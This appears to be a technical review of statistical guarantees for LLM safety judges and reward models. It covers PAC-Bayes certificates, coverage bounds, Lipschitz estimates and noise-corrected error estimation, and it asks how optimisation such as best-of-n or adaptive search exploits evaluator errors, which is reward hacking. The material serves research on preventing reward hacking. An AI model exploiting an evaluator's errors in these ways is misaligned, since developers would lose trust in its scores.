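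Labels that developers hold back for testing can't also train the evaluator. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid this trade-off with a PAC-Bayes bound, which certifies a judge on the same labels that trained it. The bound is useful only if a short string of bits can describe what the judge learned. A counting argument shows why. At most $2^b$ judges have a description of $b$ bits. For any one of them, the chance that its true error exceeds its measured error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$ with $n$ labels. Setting the total, $2^be^{-2nt^2}$, equal to $\delta$ gives a margin of

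$$t=\sqrt{\frac{b\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all these judges at once, including whichever one the training produces. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter version that allows descriptions of any length.

They adapted five open safety judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets of examples labelled safe or unsafe. The usual method, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Describing these matrices took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and LoRA's bounds were vacuous on all four datasets. The team's compact method trains as little as one number per layer, rounds it to two bits, and stores a single scale for all the layers. Describing this takes 80 bits for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The table gives the range across the five judges, and the certificates hold with 95% confidence.

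| Dataset | Labels | Test error, LoRA | Test error, compact method | Certified error, compact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The judges that the method can certify are less accurate than the ones it can't, and an ordinary test may give a better guarantee. The best LoRA judge was wrong on 8.7% of Egida's 196 test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for choosing that judge from 45 variants, limits its true error to about 22%, well below the best PAC-Bayes certificate. Lamb and colleagues also find that ordinary test-based bounds become tighter than theirs once developers hold back about 10% of the labels on the two small datasets, or 1% on Aegis. Their method is most useful to developers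 who can't spare that many labels.

Each certificate applies to a fixed generator, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of user prompts. Training the generator against the judge changes the generator, so the certificate covers only the error on known data. The coverage bound can extend the certificate to an optimised policy, but only if the optimisation is light. The lowest certified error rate is 16.9%, and best-of-n can multiply the error rate by up to $n$, so the bound on the gap exceeds 1 at best-of-6.

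### Distance from known data

Developers can estimate KL divergence from a sample of the policy's outputs, but the sample can miss rare outputs that dominate the chi-squared divergence and the largest ratio of policy to reference probability. Suppose the reference model gives some output once in a billion times, the policy gives it once in a thousand, and the two otherwise barely differ. The KL divergence is then about 0.013, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. A sample of 500 policy outputs has a 61% chance of missing that output. If it does, the estimate of average coverage, which is the policy-to-reference ratio averaged over the policy's outputs, would be about 1 instead of 1,001.

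A cap on the ratio removes the need for an estimate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, enforce such a cap by rejection sampling, which discards some outputs. If no output becomes more than $B$ times as likely as before, average coverage is at most $B$ and KL divergence is at most $\log B$. For $B=10$, those limits are 10 and 2.3, and they hold however rare the outputs are.

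Calculating the distance between the policy and the reference policy requires the probability of each output under both. When a policy acts in an environment over many steps, the distance also depends on how often it reaches each situation, which can't be calculated from the model's output probabilities alone. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, estimate the ratio of the two policies' frequencies with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell their behaviour apart. They prove that its average error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

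That average is taken over the reference distribution, so rare outputs barely affect it. In the one-in-a-billion example, a discriminator that gave the rare output a ratio of 1 instead of a million would have an average error of only 0.001, but would miss nearly all of the chi-squared divergence. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method had trained its discriminator too little, and that longer training made policies visit unfamiliar situations less often. In simulations of a pandemic and of blood glucose control, the discriminators detected no unfamiliar behaviour, but the team warns that they may have missed rare events.

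### Smoothness

Sampled slopes can only underestimate a network's Lipschitz constant, so a certificate has to come from the network's weights. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a paper on certified Lipschitz estimates, notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently for every network. Practical methods therefore compute an upper bound.

Multiplying the layers' norms gives a valid upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, but often a very loose one, because different layers may not reach their maximum stretch on the same input. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ by adding two units, one active for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$. Each of its two layers has a norm of $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. For ten such blocks in sequence, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

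Tighter limits take more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices, to analyse the layers jointly. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* splits the calculation into small problems, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. It also tightens the limit by considering only a chosen region of inputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* that such local limits improved accuracy on image recognition, because loose global limits force a network to be smoother than necessary. But a local limit holds only within its region, so developers would also have to keep the optimiser there.

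Most language-model judges and reward models are transformers, for which the trade-off between smoothness and accuracy is severe. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter model with a certified Lipschitz constant below 10 that reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy raised the certified bound to $10^{264}$. The true constant may be far smaller, but a guarantee can only use the certified bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) lists large transformers among the field's remaining challenges.

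Even a perfect method would certify only the evaluator's constant, so the true objective's constant has to come from knowledge of the task. Mou and colleagues derive theirs by proof from the rules of advertising auctions, but the result includes the highest return on any impression, which past records can underestimate.

### What reference data cannot show

Some guarantees assume a known correlation between the score and true performance on the reference policy's behaviour. Suppose a policy's score is one standard deviation above the reference average and its chi-squared divergence is 2. Liu and colleagues' theorem then guarantees an improvement in true performance of at least 0.46 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, but allows a loss of up to 0.52 if it is 0.4. They say there is no principled way to choose the correlation when nobody can measure true performance.

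Even when the correlation is known exactly, the true reward can be arbitrarily bad for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the reward for that behaviour doesn't affect the correlation. When Liu and colleagues computed worst-case returns, meaning the lowest true performance that the assumed correlation allows, they left out runs containing such behaviour and reported its frequency separately. Their worst-case figures therefore exclude the cases where the assumptions don't limit how bad the true reward can be.

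### Two noisy standards of quality

A panel of judges can't detect a mistake they all share from their scores alone, so measuring it takes an outside standard of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. An anchor can be another reward model, which has its own errors. Let $e$ be the error of the panel's average score and $\eta_1$ the anchor's error, both with mean zero. Subtracting the anchor's value from the panel's average score leaves $e-\eta_1$. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the variance of this difference is $\text{Var}(e)+\text{Var}(\eta_1)$, so the anchor's noise makes the panel's error look larger than it is.

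A second anchor, with error $\eta_2$, can remove this noise. Multiplying the two differences and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)]=\text{Var}(e)-\text{Cov}(e,\eta_1)-\text{Cov}(e,\eta_2)+\text{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

Only $\text{Var}(e)$ remains if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with the panel's and with each other. In a simulation where the panel's error had variance 0.625 and each anchor's had variance 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

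The method fails if both anchors share the judges' mistakes, because the shared bias cancels out of both differences used in the estimate. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

Drawing two answers to each prompt and using the difference between them removes any error that affects both equally. Adding a Hoeffding margin then turns the estimate into a certificate. With 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, the median estimate of the variance was 0.017 and the margin was 0.61. The certificate was valid but uninformative for all 855 combinations of judges, scoring rule and number of candidates. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

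Those extra pairs would not be enough to make this certificate useful. With a certified variance $v$, it limits how much the panel overrates the chosen answer, relative to a typical answer to the same prompt, to

$$\sqrt{2v\log(K/\delta)}+\frac c3\log(K/\delta),$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $c=2$ is the largest possible error on this scale. For 32 candidates and $\delta=0.025$, the second term alone is 4.8. It allows for rare, large errors, which a small variance does not rule out. The paper's sharper formula would also remain at its maximum of 2, even if the variance were known to be exactly 0.017.

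Certifying a limit on the average overstatement across prompts requires less evidence. With 100,000 pairs, the certified variance would be about 0.034, and the coverage bound for best-of-4 would be $\sqrt{4\times0.034}=0.37$. This bound is informative, but it requires a very large number of labels for a modest amount of optimisation.

The two-anchor method also had nothing to correct in the mathematics test, because the first anchor was an exact check of the answer. That check has no noise, so squaring the first difference would have been enough. The second anchor was a reward model, and if it shared any of the judges' errors, including it made the estimated variance too low.

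### When the optimiser reacts to the evaluator

The coverage bound holds for every policy at once, so it stays valid however the optimiser uses the scores. Developers only need to keep the evaluator fixed and measure the coverage of the final policy. PAC-Bayes certificates likewise hold for every judge at once, so developers can use the same labels to train a judge and certify it.

A guarantee about the errors of particular candidates is more fragile. Afrin and Shihab's limit of $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on the average overstatement in best-of-$K$ sampling assumes that all the candidates come from a fixed distribution. They prove that it still holds when each new candidate depends on earlier scores if, at every step $k$ and for every number $\lambda$,

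$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda e_k}\mid\text{everything so far}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2v/2}.$$

The next candidate's error must average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, whatever the search has found so far. The candidates do not have to be independent.

Suppose a fifth of a model's answers use bullet points, and the evaluator overrates those by 0.4 and underrates the others by 0.1. Its errors then average zero. If the search starts proposing only bulleted answers because they have scored well, the expected next error is 0.4 and the condition fails. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break the condition in this way.

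The same problem arises when a system uses scores to decide how long to keep working. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, study a controller that can give its current answer, return a safer one, or continue computing. Its regret is at most twice the sum of the error bars along its path, provided that the error bars are valid in every situation the controller can reach. The error bars for the decision to continue were designed to hold 90% of the time. On held-out problems, they held 88% of the time when continuing meant drawing more answers and 86% when it meant revising a draft. These figures don't establish the condition for the regret bound, because they test predictions of eventual success without subtracting anything for later computation.

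One way to keep a certificate valid is to finish optimising before collecting the data for it. *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires developers to freeze the policy and the critic, the network that predicts future reward, before an audit on independent data. If the data are too weak to support a finite bound, the method returns an infinite one.

Prinster and colleagues let developers use the same data to choose a policy and guarantee its safety. Reusing data this way ordinarily favours policies whose risk the data understate, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Their method starts from a policy already known to be safe and labels the harm in a sample of its outputs. It then loosens a cap on the probability ratio step by step, reweights the labelled harm at each step, and stops before the estimated risk, plus a correction, first exceeds the developers'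 limit. This guarantees that the chosen policy's expected harm stays within that limit. The guarantee requires real labels and an environment that does not change, but not an accurate evaluator.

### Bounds as guarantees and as training penalties

A bound whose constants nobody can certify may still help developers decide what to penalise during training. Mou and colleagues describe improvement within a "theoretically certified neighborhood" of good logged plans, but with their measured constants the bound allows an error twice as large as the best logged plan's quality. They tuned the strengths of the penalties that the bound suggested, and those penalties raised sales in live tests.

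The case for using bounds this way is that some unknown constants don't affect which policy is best. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise the lowest true performance that an assumed correlation between score and true reward allows. The mean and standard deviation of the true reward only shift and rescale the value of this objective. The policies they trained on this objective had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the method in *Correlated Proxies*, which also uses a chi-squared penalty.

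The main objection is that developers still need a way to set the strength of the penalty. The assumed correlation affects which policy is best, and Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier method chose this correlation by looking at true rewards, which developers would not have in practice. A strength that worked for one evaluator may also be too weak for the next, and developers cannot detect this from a vacuous bound.

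Developers can use a bound just to design penalties if they can safely test the finished policy on true labels, because the test provides the guarantee. Otherwise, the bound itself would have to show that the policy is safe.
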